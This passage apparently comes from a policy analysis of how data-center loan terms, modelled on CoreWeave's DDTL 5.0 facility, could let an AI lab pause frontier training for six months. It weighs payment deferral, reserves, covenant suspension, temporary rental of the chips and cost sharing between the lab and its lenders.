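Deferral would reduce the reserve. The table assumes that the halt begins just after the subsidiary borrows the money, the final repayment date stays the same, and the DSCR was 1.60 before the halt.

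| Terms for a six-month halt | Cash needed for lenders during the halt | Monthly installment afterwards | DSCR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deferral | $369 million | $61.5 million | 1.60 |
| Principal deferred, interest paid | $128 million | $67.1 million | 1.47 |
| Principal and interest deferred | Nothing | $70.0 million | 1.41 |

Even after a full deferral, the ratio would stay above the 1.35 that DDTL 5.0 requires, as long as the lab resumed paying its normal fees.

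Deferring only the principal looks like the best compromise. Under the reserve rule in DDTL 5.0, the subsidiary would already hold about $103 million, enough for almost five months of interest, and would need only about $24 million more to cover six months. It would also need money for running costs, which were 40 percent of the loan payments in the earlier DDTL 5.0 example and would be about $148 million over six months here.

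A full $369 million reserve would require $266 million more than the DDTL 5.0 rule does. If the subsidiary borrowed that extra money at 8.5 percent and earned 4 percent on it, the increase would cost it about $12 million a year, or 0.4 percent of the loan. CoreWeave's agreement also provides for a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) from a bank rated A- or higher. At an assumed fee of 2 percent, covering the $266 million this way would cost about $5 million a year.

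The repayment schedule affects the reserve much more than the interest rate does. Six months of payments on the chip loan would come to $356 million at 7 percent interest and $382 million at 10 percent. A $3 billion building loan repaid over twenty years at 7 percent would need a six-month reserve of only $140 million.

Lenders might also want a higher interest rate for the right to defer. They charge an extra percentage point on DDTL 5.5, which outlasts its customer contracts. On $3 billion, that would come to $30 million a year. A six-month deferral should cost less, since the customer is expected to return, but lenders have never priced one.

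### Suspending the covenant test

A reserve can pay the installments, but it does not count as income in the DSCR test. Because the DDTL 5.0 test looks back three months, the borrower could still fail it after the lab had resumed paying. Suppose fees stop for six months, the reserve pays every installment, and normal fees then resume:

| Monthly test after fees resume | DSCR |
|---|---|
| First | 0.27 |
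| Second | 0.93 |
| Third | 1.60 |

The suspension would therefore need to cover the monthly tests during the halt and two after it. The cloud company could instead use its existing right to fix a breach by adding cash, but it would have to find that money at a bad time.

Lenders could ask for protections in return. For example, they could bar the subsidiary from sending cash to its parent until it has repaid the deferred amounts, and require it to report regularly on the halt. *Indicative Heads of Terms for Hurricane Loan* (2018), a template from the bond-market trade group ICMA, requires similar reports on a country's recovery.

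### Letting another customer use the chips

DDTL 5.0 already allows a replacement when a customer contract fails, but a paused lab would probably want its chips back. A pause clause could let the subsidiary rent the chips to another customer for six months and then return them to the lab.

If the ratio of fees to loan payments were the same as in the earlier DDTL 5.0 example, the lab would normally pay $123 million a month. If lenders deferred the principal, a temporary customer would need to pay 37 percent of that to cover the running costs and interest. CoreWeave says shorter contracts often have higher prices, but it was describing contracts of about three years. There may be few companies that want a large cluster for six months.

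The clause would also need to keep a rival from using the chips for frontier training. The lab could insist that the temporary customer run only existing models, and it could agree to cover any rent the subsidiary lost because of that restriction.

### Sharing the cost between the lab and its lenders

One way to share the cost of a pause is for the lab to pay the running costs and interest while lenders wait for their principal and the cloud company goes without its profit. The table assumes that no temporary customer rents the chips and that running costs stay the same.

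| Over six months | Normal terms | Shared terms |
|---|---|---|
| The lab pays | $739 million | $276 million |
| Running costs | $148 million | $148 million |
| Lenders receive | $369 million | $128 million |
| The cloud company keeps | $222 million | Nothing |

The lab would pay $463 million less during the halt. If it later paid all of this with interest, the lenders and the cloud company would only be paid late. If the contract instead forgave the $222 million owed to the cloud company, the cloud company would lose that money, and would probably charge higher fees from the start to cover the risk.

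There is a good argument for making the lab repay most of it, since the lab decides when to pause and knows most about its models. The lab could also pay a surcharge. DDTL 5.0 charges 2 percentage points of extra interest on overdue amounts after a default. The same surcharge on $463 million would cost about $9 million a year, too little to deter a lab from pausing if it was seriously worried about its models. It wouldn't deter a lab that was running out of money either, so lenders would still want proof that the lab could afford to resume payments.
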